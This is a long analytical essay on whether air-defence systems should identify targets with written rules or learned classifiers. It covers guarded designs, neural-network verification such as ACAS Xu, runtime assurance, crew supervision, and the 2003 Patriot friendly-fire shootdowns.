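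Hawley does not conclude that the Army should have used learned classifiers. His remark covers the whole automatic engagement logic, and his definition of brittleness could also apply to a network. A network can indicate ambiguity by giving a jet that looks half like a missile a score near 50%. But it can also give an unusual target a confident score, such as the 0.3% for the slow drone in the earlier example.

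Hawley's 2007 report also contains evidence against learned classifiers. Operational tests before 2003 had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, and developers looked for technical solutions, including more artificial intelligence and "non-cooperative target recognition", the recognition of an aircraft from its echo without any reply from it. Range profiles and micro-Doppler serve the same purpose. According to Hawley, the system and its crew together were still not reliable enough at classification and identification. He gives no details of those methods, so the failure is only weak evidence about networks trained today, but better signatures had been promised as the solution once before.

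### An error rate or a readable mechanism

Proponents of learned classifiers also argue that a pilot flying home past an air-defence battery needs to know how often the battery mistakes jets like theirs for missiles. Reading a rule does not reveal that error rate. Testers can measure it by running the classifier on thousands of tracks of known class and counting the mistakes, and this works equally well for a program that nobody can read. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs because of trial results, even though the mechanism is poorly understood.

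This is a good argument for testing, but testers can count a written rule's mistakes in the same way, so it favours networks only where they make fewer. Measuring mistakes also does not protect anyone by itself. The Army's tests had revealed Patriot's misclassifications, but the software upgrades did not fully correct them.

Defenders of rules reply that a measured rate holds only for the conditions tested. Ahmad and colleagues, several of whom work for Thales, warn that published accuracy figures often come from simulations or from strong, clear echoes, so it is hard to judge performance in operation. Tong and colleagues tested small commercial drones on planned flights, so their 80% does not measure performance on winged attack drones. Accuracy can vary even within one radar network. *Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance* (White, 2024) reports over 98%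 for drones with visible rotor traces and about 90% for those without. An overall figure therefore depends on the mix of drones, and accuracy can fall much further when the site or the targets change.

Careless test design can also inflate the figure. *EchoHawk* warns in its subtitle of "session-level data leakage", which occurs when parts of the same recording session end up in both the training set and the test set. The network can then score well by matching that day's background noise. Assigning each session entirely to one set avoids this, but the test still leaves out conditions that nobody recorded. Measuring the rate of errors as rare as the loss of a friendly jet also requires a very large number of test tracks.

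Outside the tested range, a written rule keeps its advantage because a reader can still work out how it will label a given track. Test results alone don't show how a network will label tracks there.

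## The case for keeping a learned classifier inside explicit limits

Some engineers answer that designers can use both rules and networks. A battery can use a network to classify the radar echo and still block any engagement that breaks a few written conditions that the network cannot change. ARI calls trained models a "fundamentally different class of software" from the if-then code in Patriot and Aegis, but both kinds can run in one system. Most of the evidence for this design comes from aircraft control, where engineers have put simple safety limits around pilots and complex software, and it applies only partly to air defence.

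### Conditions the network cannot override

On its own, the invented learned classifier from the earlier example labels a track a missile whenever the score exceeds 50%. In a guarded design, the system recommends an engagement only if four hard conditions also hold:

- the closing speed is between 400 and 1,000 metres per second;
- the track's course will bring it within 2 kilometres of the battery;
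- the track has sent no valid IFF reply;
- the track is outside the corridor assigned to returning aircraft.

Ordinary code checks these conditions after the network produces its score, so even a very high score can't make up for a failed condition. In the table, every track is heading for the battery.

| Track | Learned score | Failed condition | Engagement recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile, 800 m/s, 30°, silent | 98% | none | yes |
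| Friendly jet, 700 m/s, 30°, valid IFF reply | 73% | IFF | no |
| Friendly jet, 520 m/s, 20°, silent, inside corridor | 55% | corridor | no |
| The same jet outside the corridor | 55% | none | yes, wrongly |
| Ballistic missile, 1,500 m/s, 60°, silent | over 99.9999% | speed | no |
| Anti-radiation missile, 800 m/s, 30°, silent, inside corridor | 98% | corridor | no, wrongly |

The guard restores the IFF veto that the learned classifier lacked. It also stops the classifier from acting on ballistic missiles, which another part of the system would have to handle. It doesn't help with the slow drone that scored 0.3%, because it can only remove recommendations. Designers could add a test for unfamiliar inputs as a fifth condition, though such tests also make mistakes.

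### A ceiling on false engagements

Let F be the set of friendly tracks, G the set of tracks that meet every hard condition, and N the set that the network labels as missiles. The system recommends engaging only tracks that are in both G and N. The false recommendations are therefore the tracks in F, G and N together, and there cannot be more of these than there are tracks in F and G:

false engagements ≤ friendly tracks that enter the guarded region.

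No term on the right-hand side depends on the network, so the ceiling holds even if the network was poorly trained, conditions have changed or an enemy has tampered with the weights.

Suppose 10,000 friendly tracks pass the battery in a month. Of these, 200 send no valid IFF reply, 20 of those are also outside the corridor, and only 4 of the 20 are fast enough and heading for the battery. The system can then recommend at most 4 false engagements. If tests show that the network mislabels a tenth of such tracks as missiles, the expected number is 0.4. If the network fails completely in the field and labels everything a missile, the system recommends 4 false engagements, whereas the same network without the limits could recommend 10,000.

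A battery that used the four conditions without a network would also engage those four tracks. Adding a network to a fixed set of rules can therefore only reduce false engagements. That advantage disappears if designers loosen the rules because they trust the network.

The guard makes the system miss some threats. If 18 of 20 attacking missiles meet the hard conditions and the network recognises 17 of those, the system misses three, two of them because of the guard. Dropping the corridor condition might catch one more missile, but if a fifth of all silent tracks are fast and heading for the battery, it would also raise the maximum number of friendly tracks the network could misclassify from 4 to 40. Limits that are too broad protect few pilots. A guard built from Patriot's broad 2003 criteria would not have excluded the Tornado, so its crew's safety would have depended on the network.

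Planners also need to count how often the conditions fail together, because multiplying their separate rates gives the wrong answer when failures share a cause. For example, damage that silences a transponder may also disable the navigation equipment. If half of the 200 silent aircraft strayed from the corridor, the ceiling would be 20. The ceiling also depends on the battery's own equipment. If the IFF interrogator broke down, all 10,000 friendly tracks would appear silent, and at the original rates 200 of them would enter the guarded region.

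### Bounding a network's output in advance

A guard limits the harm a network can do while it runs. Formal verification aims to prove beforehand that no input in a given range will make the network give certain outputs. A test checks only one input at a time, so testing can miss values that a proof would cover.

The simplest method, interval bounds, works out the lowest and highest value each unit of the network can take. Take one unit that computes

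score = max(0, 2a − b),

where a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The score is lowest when a is as small and b as large as possible, which gives 2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2. It is highest in the opposite case, at 2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8. If the unit raises an alarm above a threshold of 1, it will raise one for every input in these ranges.

The same arithmetic applies to the missile classifier. For tracks closing at no more than 300 metres per second and descending at no more than 30 degrees, z is at most 3 + 3 + 2 − 9 = −1, even without an IFF reply. The score is therefore at most 27%, so the classifier cannot label such a track a missile.

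Interval bounds become too loose in larger networks because they don't account for how values depend on each other. Suppose a lies between 0 and 0.2, two units both compute max(0, a), and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two units as unrelated and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Splitting the range of a into halves narrows this to between −0.1 and 0.1. Modern tools split repeatedly and also carry formulas through the network that record how each value depends on the inputs.

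Splitting can take a very long time. A ReLU, a unit that computes max(0, x), either passes x on or outputs zero. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations of these states, or about 2 × 10^90. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### The ACAS Xu proofs

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It either instructs the aircraft to make a gentle or sharp turn left or right, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its original logic filled a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for some certified aircraft computers. Developers built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks occupying less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft.

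Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations cannot rule out a bad answer between the tested points. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. In the paper's experiments, often only about a tenth of the units needed splitting.

They checked ten properties. One was that a network never reports "clear of conflict" in specified encounters with an intruder directly ahead, and they proved it for all 42 networks tested. Another limited the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower. They proved this for 41 networks, using more than four days of computing time, and ran out of time on the other four. A third property failed. After a gentle left turn with large vertical separation, the network should either report "clear of conflict" or continue the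 gentle turn, but after about 11 hours Reluplex found an input where it did neither. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the team planned to retrain the network.

All these proofs concern single outputs, but a collision depends on a sequence of turns. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) notes that such proofs "do not imply closed-loop collision avoidance". By the time of Genin, Papusha and colleagues' *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, researchers had verified about 50 safety properties of ACAS Xu, but verifying the cumulative effect of many decisions was still a challenge. A target classifier has a similar problem because it scores each track repeatedly, and a single wrong score may be enough to start an engagement.

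### What verification tools can handle now

Tools for verifying neural networks have improved a great deal since 2017. An annual competition tests them on shared problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets. The ACAS Xu properties, some of which once took days to check, now have a limit of 116 seconds each. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network.

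The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It solved 3,108 problems, and the organisers list no wrong answers for it.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, supplied properties for a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts, and some of them would also suit a classifier that works on track records. Monotonicity properties require that moving an input in one direction never moves the output the wrong way. If-then properties require the output to stay in a given range when the inputs do. In air defence, the equivalents might be that a higher speed never lowers the missile score, or that slow, shallow tracks never score above 50%. A guard could enforce the second rule without any proof,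 even after retraining. Proofs are more useful for comparisons between inputs, such as monotonicity, which a check on a single track cannot enforce.

Proofs about images are harder to obtain. One network in the competition labels 83.5% of small test photographs correctly. When every pixel value may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays correct for only 66.0% of the photographs. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. In some of the remaining cases a small change does alter the label, and in others the tool ran out of time.

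The verification tools can also be wrong. The organisers recorded one answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT and 955 from Agate as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Agate was a new, unfinished tool with a late bug. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce proofs that other software can check, which an air force relying on such proofs would also want.

### A simple monitor over a complex component

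In runtime assurance, a complex component, such as a pilot or a neural network, normally controls a vehicle while a simple monitor watches the vehicle's state. If the vehicle is about to become unsafe, the monitor hands control to a backup. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the monitor does not depend on how the main component works, so engineers can replace or retrain that component without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the component itself.

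The US Air Force's Auto GCAS, which stops F-16s from flying into the ground, is a working example. It repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. An early tally in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

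The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers therefore made the system wait until an alert pilot would already have acted, about 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

Collins Aerospace has tried the idea behind Auto GCAS, which supervises a person, on a neural network. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which the network steered a taxiing aircraft by estimating the centreline's position from camera images. The team deliberately trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. Monitors using GPS, inertial sensors and conventional image processing independently estimated the aircraft's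 position, and slowed or stopped it when it was likely to leave the taxiway. The network failed under this distribution shift, but the aircraft stayed safe.

The aircraft had two things that made this possible and that a missile battery lacks. The first is a safe fallback, because an aircraft can stop on a taxiway. A battery's fallback is to hold its fire, which can get its crew killed if the track is a missile. The second is an independent measurement of the quantity the network estimates. GPS gives the aircraft's position without using the camera, while the nearest equivalent for a radar track is IFF, which gives no answer when a friendly aircraft's transponder has failed. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors that are simpler to verify than the network. For target classification they may not be able to, because a monitor that could reliably recognise friendly aircraft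 would itself be the classifier they are trying to build.

Newer systems soften the takeover. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe flights of a modified F-16 in September 2024 whose software used

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command,

with λ rising towards 1 as the aircraft approached a limit. The system passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft still exceeded its g limits by a fraction of a g, because it responds to commands with a short delay. Blending of this kind is no use for launching an interceptor, which a battery either fires or does not.

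### Properties that nobody can write down

Auto GCAS can work because whether an aircraft is about to hit the ground depends on its position, its speed and the terrain, and the software has all three. No formula applied to radar echoes can pick out a friendly aircraft, because that depends on who sent it, and both sides may fly the same model. Engineers also have no exact formula for telling a jet from a missile by its echoes. If they had one, they could use it instead of a network.

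Verifiers therefore usually prove something weaker, called local robustness. They take a recorded input x that a person has already labelled, and prove that the network gives the same label to every input x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every measurement i,

where δ is a small number. Most of the competition's image problems have this form. The proof assumes that the network's label for x was right, and it covers only inputs very close to x.

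Real changes in conditions can easily fall outside the range that a proof covers. Suppose three neighbouring cells of a range profile read 0, 1, 0, and a small turn of the aircraft moves the peak by one cell, giving 0, 0, 1. The aircraft is the same, but two measurements have changed by 1, so a proof for changes of up to δ = 0.05 does not cover the new profile.

Researchers can try to describe larger changes with a model. One set of problems in the 2026 competition joins a classifier of handwritten digits to a second network that produces slanted versions of each digit. The tools must prove that the classifier classifies all of these versions correctly. Such a proof covers the slants the second network can produce, which may differ from those in people's handwriting. An equivalent proof for radar would need a model of how echoes change with angle, weather and jamming, and its value would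 depend on how accurate that model was.

People can also write down the wrong property. Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. Thirty-five networks failed, but the team later judged their behaviour acceptable because the networks were designed to favour repeating their previous advice.

In air defence, the conditions that people can write down mostly describe what friendly pilots are supposed to do: answer the IFF challenge, stay in the corridor and keep to the agreed speed. A guard built from these conditions firmly protects a pilot who meets them, but a pilot with a dead transponder who has strayed from the corridor and is diving fast towards the battery depends entirely on the network's score.

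## The case that crews, procedures and acquisition matter more than the kind of classifier

A crew that notices the mistake may still save that pilot by stopping the launch. Some engineering psychologists and scholars of military accidents think the crew, its procedures and the way the armed forces bought the system matter more than whether the classifier uses rules or a network. They argue that any classifier will sometimes be wrong, and that whether a friendly aircrew then dies depends on these other factors. Most of the evidence comes from Patriot, and much of it from Hawley.

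### From operator to monitor

Hawley's argument starts with the operator's job, which automatic mode changes from ordering each launch to watching the software and stepping in when it goes wrong. Psychologists call this supervisory control.

People are bad at watching a display when little happens on it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites studies in which even highly motivated operators struggled to do so for more than about half an hour. Designers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but operators can fill it in without thinking. After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When something goes wrong, operators who have only been watching are slower to work out what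 it is and have had little practice at fixing it.

Better software can make this worse. Hawley and colleagues report a finding that the more reliable an automated system is, the more harm it does when it fails. An invented example shows how this could cancel out an improvement:

friendly tracks engaged = tracks mislabelled × share of those mistakes the crew misses.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 20 of 10,000 friendly tracks as missiles and an alert crew misses a quarter of the mistakes, so the battery engages 5 friendly aircraft. An improved classifier mislabels only 8, but the crew now sees so few mistakes that it stops checking carefully and misses three quarters of them, so the battery engages 6 friendly aircraft.

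Hawley calls the range between manual control and fully reliable automation the "dangerous middle ground". The software is not reliable enough to run unsupervised, and the crew is in a poor position to correct its errors. He regards accidents there as "normal" in the sense of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complex systems inevitably fail through interactions nobody expected.

Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. US policy required "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term, and in Hawley's experience officials considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console. He concludes that an automated system with a badly prepared crew is in effect fully automatic.

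All of Hawley's experience with Patriot involved a system that used written rules. Engineers could read the rules, but that did not keep crews out of the middle ground. An operator who trusts the machine has no reason to review its criteria while a track is closing.

Hawley wants commanders to accept that the system makes mistakes, and crews to learn from experience when to doubt it. He does not want people to take every decision back from the system, because too little trust is also dangerous. A crew that questioned each label during a large salvo of ballistic missiles would fall behind.

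### Similar software, different procedures

If organisations matter this much, two of them could use similar software and fail in different ways. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the Army's use of Patriot, which they describe as biased towards the system, with the Navy's use of Aegis, which they describe as biased towards the human. The Army shot down two friendly aircraft after the software mislabelled them. In the Navy's best-known error, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew reported that the aircraft was descending, although Aegis had correctly shown it climbing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

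A change in procedure can also remove a danger without any change to the classifier. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in that war. Hawley points out that the order effectively removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives too fast for a battery to ask permission. There were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so the order protected friendly pilots and the loss of missile defence did no harm.

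### An operating philosophy for a different war

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success, counting eight of the nine engagements of enemy missiles as successful and the ninth as probably so. But it found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software "seemed to be a poor match to the conditions". Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would have suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war there were few enemy missiles and a very large number of friendly flights.

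The Board named two other shortfalls. Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot also exchanged too little information with Aegis and with AWACS radar aircraft, so a battery could be "very much alone". Both findings support the view that the kind of classifier is secondary. A learned classifier in the same battery would have lacked the same IFF replies and the same data from other radars, although it might have depended less on IFF if it also analysed the radar echo.

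The Board recommended "more operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training. This seems to conflict with Hawley's view that it is, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The two positions are compatible if operators take part in each decision instead of watching for mistakes, but there often isn't time for that when the target is a ballistic missile.

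The Army tried one such change by adding a fire coordination centre, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis ship, to the battalion command post. The aim was for a team with a fuller picture to make the firing decision instead of two people in a battery's van. When the Army tested this together with new Patriot software, Hawley found that friendly shootdowns like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The crews had prepared poorly for the test, so it doesn't show whether the new arrangement could work. Hawley also wants training to use difficult cases in place of rote drills.

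### Accidents that begin in acquisition

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that existing theories of military accidents concentrate on what happens after a system enters service, when its designers have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. He cites a study of military aviation accidents that places 70 to 90 percent of those decisions at the concept stage.

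The US Defense Department has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor then designs and builds the program, testers try it, and finally the forces receive it. The people who will use the software mostly give feedback during testing, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding expects this to cause accidents in three ways: displays confuse their users, developers fail to learn how crews will operate the system, and faults that testers find go unfixed. Aegis and Patriot provide an example of each.

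The confusing Aegis display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so crews had to compare altitude readings taken at different times and work out the rate themselves. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, asked for an indicator showing the rate, but RCA did not include it. Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed the written requirements with RCA in a single meeting of a few hours. The missing indicator may have contributed to the Vincennes crew's mistake about the airliner. RCA's managers had reasons for leaving it out, since display space was limited, more figures might have overloaded the crew, and the width of the radar beam made the rate hard to calculate accurately.

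In 1991, Patriot crews ran the system's computer for long periods without restarting it, which made its tracking of incoming missiles less and less precise. Specialists knew about this problem and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for that long. As a result, a battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The fault was an arithmetic error in tracking, so neither a better classification rule nor a neural network would have prevented it.

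The remaining fault was Patriot's known tendency to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army also left this fault out of operator training. Hawley adds that the Army assumed operators would make up for the software's classification errors and never tested whether they could. He also writes that, under the Army's rules, the programme manager had to submit a plan to fix any equipment fault found in testing. If the fault was in training or procedures, the independent evaluator could inform the responsible command but could not require a plan.

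Ding makes a good case that these faults began long before the accidents. There is less evidence that involving users earlier would have prevented them, because none of the air-defence systems he studied was developed that way. His one example of software built with continuous user feedback planned evacuation flights from Kabul in 2021, which is a very different task from identifying a radar track. Ding also doubts that better crews alone would have made Patriot much safer, since they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the system. Here he disagrees with the Board, which wanted operators to have more control.

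### Why the kind of classifier may still matter

Supporters of rule-based classifiers can accept nearly all of this and still reject the conclusion that crews, procedures and acquisition matter more than the kind of classifier. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to attack "upstream design problems, not operator problems". Ding might agree with that, but ARI counts the choice to use machine learning as one of the upstream decisions.

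ARI also wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The proposal would exempt time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include Patriot when it faces a ballistic missile. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, according to the British inquiry, or less than ten seconds, according to Hawley. What a crew can do with a few seconds depends partly on what the classifier can show them. For track C in the earlier example, a console could show each measurement beside its limit. An operator could see at once that the track had barely qualified as a missile, and ask whether a friendly jet was due. A large network can give a score of 55%, which also indicates doubt, but the operator can't tell from the score alone what to check.

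Hawley and colleagues provide some support for this. They note that someone monitoring a machine has to know how it should behave, and that operators trust a "black box" less than a system whose logic they understand. Less trust might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003, but it could be fatal during a missile salvo.

The kind of classifier also affects what people can contribute before a system enters service. A pilot at a requirements meeting can object to a rule's 10-degree limit on descent angle because jets often descend more steeply. If the contractor is training a network, the pilot can ask for more recordings of steep descents but cannot tell how they will change the network's labels. Testers and accident investigators also benefit from rules because they can examine each condition separately.

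Supporters of learned classifiers can use the same formula to argue that a sufficiently accurate classifier would matter more than the crew. If a network mislabelled only 2 of the 10,000 friendly tracks, the battery would engage at most 2 friendly aircraft even if the crew missed every mistake, fewer than in either of the earlier cases. However, nobody has shown publicly that a classifier can be this accurate on jets and missiles in war.

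They can also point out that the Army changed little when people warned it. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automated air defence, and a senior specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. Hawley suspects that the technology may be the easiest part of the problem to fix. If so, replacing a classifier may save more lives than trying to reform the organisation that uses it.

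Hawley, the Board and Ding all studied air-defence systems that used written rules, so none of them compared rules with networks. Their evidence shows that readable rules were not enough to prevent these accidents, but it can't show whether a network would have performed any differently with the same crews and procedures.

### Where the four views part

The disagreement between the four views comes down to six questions:

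- Could people have foreseen the Patriot and Aegis errors, and could investigators trace them afterwards? If not, written rules lose much of their claimed advantage.
- How rarely must a classifier mislabel friendly aircraft when they make up almost all the traffic? The stricter the requirement, the more a battery needs hard limits or a crew's judgement in addition to its classifier.
- How much accuracy do learned target classifiers lose when the targets, sensors or surroundings change? The case for networks depends on this loss being small, or at least measurable in advance.
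- Can a classifier tell that a track is unlike anything in its data? If it can, it could pass the track to the crew instead of guessing.
- Can engineers explain a network's mistake and repair it without introducing new ones? Supporters of rules doubt it.
- Do operators understand written rules well enough to catch their errors, and would they understand a network any less? If crews understand neither, Hawley is probably right that the kind of classifier is secondary.

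## Whether the Patriot and Aegis errors could be foreseen and traced

Supporters of written rules expect to predict a rule's errors before anyone relies on it and to trace them after an accident. Three shootdowns of friendly aircraft test this claim. Patriot shot down a Tornado and an F/A-18 in 2003, both with loss of life, and an Aegis cruiser shot down a jet from the carrier it was escorting in December 2024. The claim fits the Tornado case well but the 2003 F/A-18 case much less well, because published accounts still disagree about what the radar was tracking.

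### The Tornado's descent

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The pilot had just begun to descend, at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres), when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft and killed both crew. The battery had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. Its operators challenged the track by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Ministry of Defence lists eight contributory factors, and several explain why the flight path and the missing reply both suggested a missile.

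The aircraft's descent met Patriot's broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, although the aircrew was following the published speeds and heights for returning to base. Problems with both the aircraft and the battery contributed to the missing identification reply. The battery could send Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might explain why the battery had trouble getting the codes.

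Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF before engine start, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times. Yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power supply failure of a kind that might not trigger a cockpit warning. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but a crew unaware of the failure would have had no reason to use it.

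Early press reports blamed the aircrew. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for the Texas television station CBS 11, mentions published accounts that the crew had not switched on their IFF. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* repeated a report that the Tornado had missed the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, concluded that the navigator had not switched off the IFF, either by accident or on purpose.

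First accounts of such losses are still unreliable. When the United States lost three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, its Central Command blamed Kuwaiti "air defenses", which many readers would take to mean missiles fired from the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected.

### What would have saved the Tornado

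Because Patriot's criteria were explicit, the inquiry could work out which changes would have mattered. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. A delay in firing would probably have done so too, because Patriot would have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. The inquiry also thought the criteria should have been tighter, which is slightly weaker than finding that tighter criteria would have excluded this particular descent.

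The inquiry concluded that the missing Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. Whether they did depends on what had failed in the aircraft. If a power supply shared by every mode had failed, the Tornado could not have answered a Mode 1 challenge either, and loading the codes would not have saved it.

Under the invented missile rule, waiting before firing would give the label time to correct itself in some cases but not others. Suppose a jet with a dead transponder flies towards the battery at 280 metres per second and descends at 12 degrees from 5,500 metres to 1,500, where it levels off. It loses 58 metres of height a second, so it meets the rule's angle condition for about 69 seconds and then stops counting as a missile. A crew with one minute to decide would run out of time about nine seconds before the label changed. At 20 degrees the descent takes only 42 seconds, so the same crew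 would see the change in time. But if the track were a real missile, waiting 42 seconds would use up most of the time available to shoot it down.

Anyone who compared the missile criteria with the arrival procedures for Ali Al Salem could have foreseen this error, because a normal descent with a silent transponder would look like an attack. But the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's batteries. The inquiry found that the Tornado might have taken a different route if planners had considered where the batteries were and what their missiles could reach.

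*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), McCarthy's MIT thesis on the accident, shows why tracing the label is not enough to find the cause. As far as anyone has reported, Patriot's classification software did what its designers had specified, and the accident came from how it interacted with the arrival route, the dead transponder and the missing data link. An investigator who read only the classification rule would find its loose criteria but miss these other factors. McCarthy stresses that the battery's only means of identifying the aircraft, Mode 4, failed.

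### Competing accounts of the F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery near Karbala, Iraq, fired at what its screens showed as a ballistic missile. It shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2005 that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and Hawley wrote the same in 2007. By 2017, Hawley was instead saying that the symbol on the screens had not corresponded to any object.

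| Account | What lay behind the missile symbol | What started the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley, 2017 | nothing: radar interference had created a false track, and the interceptor found the jet by itself | an order to ready the launchers, with the batteries in automatic mode |
| Riggs, 2004, from unnamed sources | the jet, displayed as a missile | an order to ready the launchers, which led to an automated launch |
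| Brookings, partly from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report | the jet, misidentified as a missile | an operator who approved the system's recommendation |

In Hawley's later account, the type of interceptor matters because the PAC-3 missile uses its own seeker for the final approach and destroys its target by hitting it. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

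Riggs gives more detail, some of which fits either explanation. The symbol came with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself, and several batteries seemed to be tracking the same missile. John Pike, an outside analyst at GlobalSecurity.org, thought each radar was reporting a separate track and the extra data had caused the computer to make an error.

The case of the other F/A-18 in White's flight suggests misclassification. On the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south, the symbol for that jet changed from "unknown" to "ballistic missile". The battery had orders to launch, but its officers took time to check the flight data and held their fire. Riggs, who had left the unit before the shootdown, got this account from unnamed sources. In the weeks before the invasion, the CBS 11 team itself saw mostly false tracks that corresponded to no aircraft.

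Engineers would need to know which explanation is right before they could repair the system. If Patriot had an accurate track of the jet and classified it as a missile, its criteria for ballistic missiles were too loose. If interference had created the track, the criteria may have been right for the measurements, and the fault lay in the radar or the software that forms tracks. In that case, tightening the criteria might not have helped.

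To trace a wrong label to its cause, an investigator needs the track's recorded speed and path, as well as the text of the rule, to compare with where the jet really was. Suppose the invented rule labelled a track as a missile. The track could have been a jet at 280 metres per second, which would mean the rule's speed limit was too low, or a false track at 1,500 metres per second, which would point to a fault in the radar.

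That recording may not exist for the F/A-18. According to Riggs, none of the electronic data recorders in the battalion that shot White down was working, and soldiers had complained that the recorders often broke and that spares were scarce. Patriot's operators could have called up the track's speed on their screens, but the missiles launched before anyone looked. A trainer from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, had also been unable to reproduce the false tracks on the system. He was trying to do so for training, and engineers with more equipment might have succeeded.

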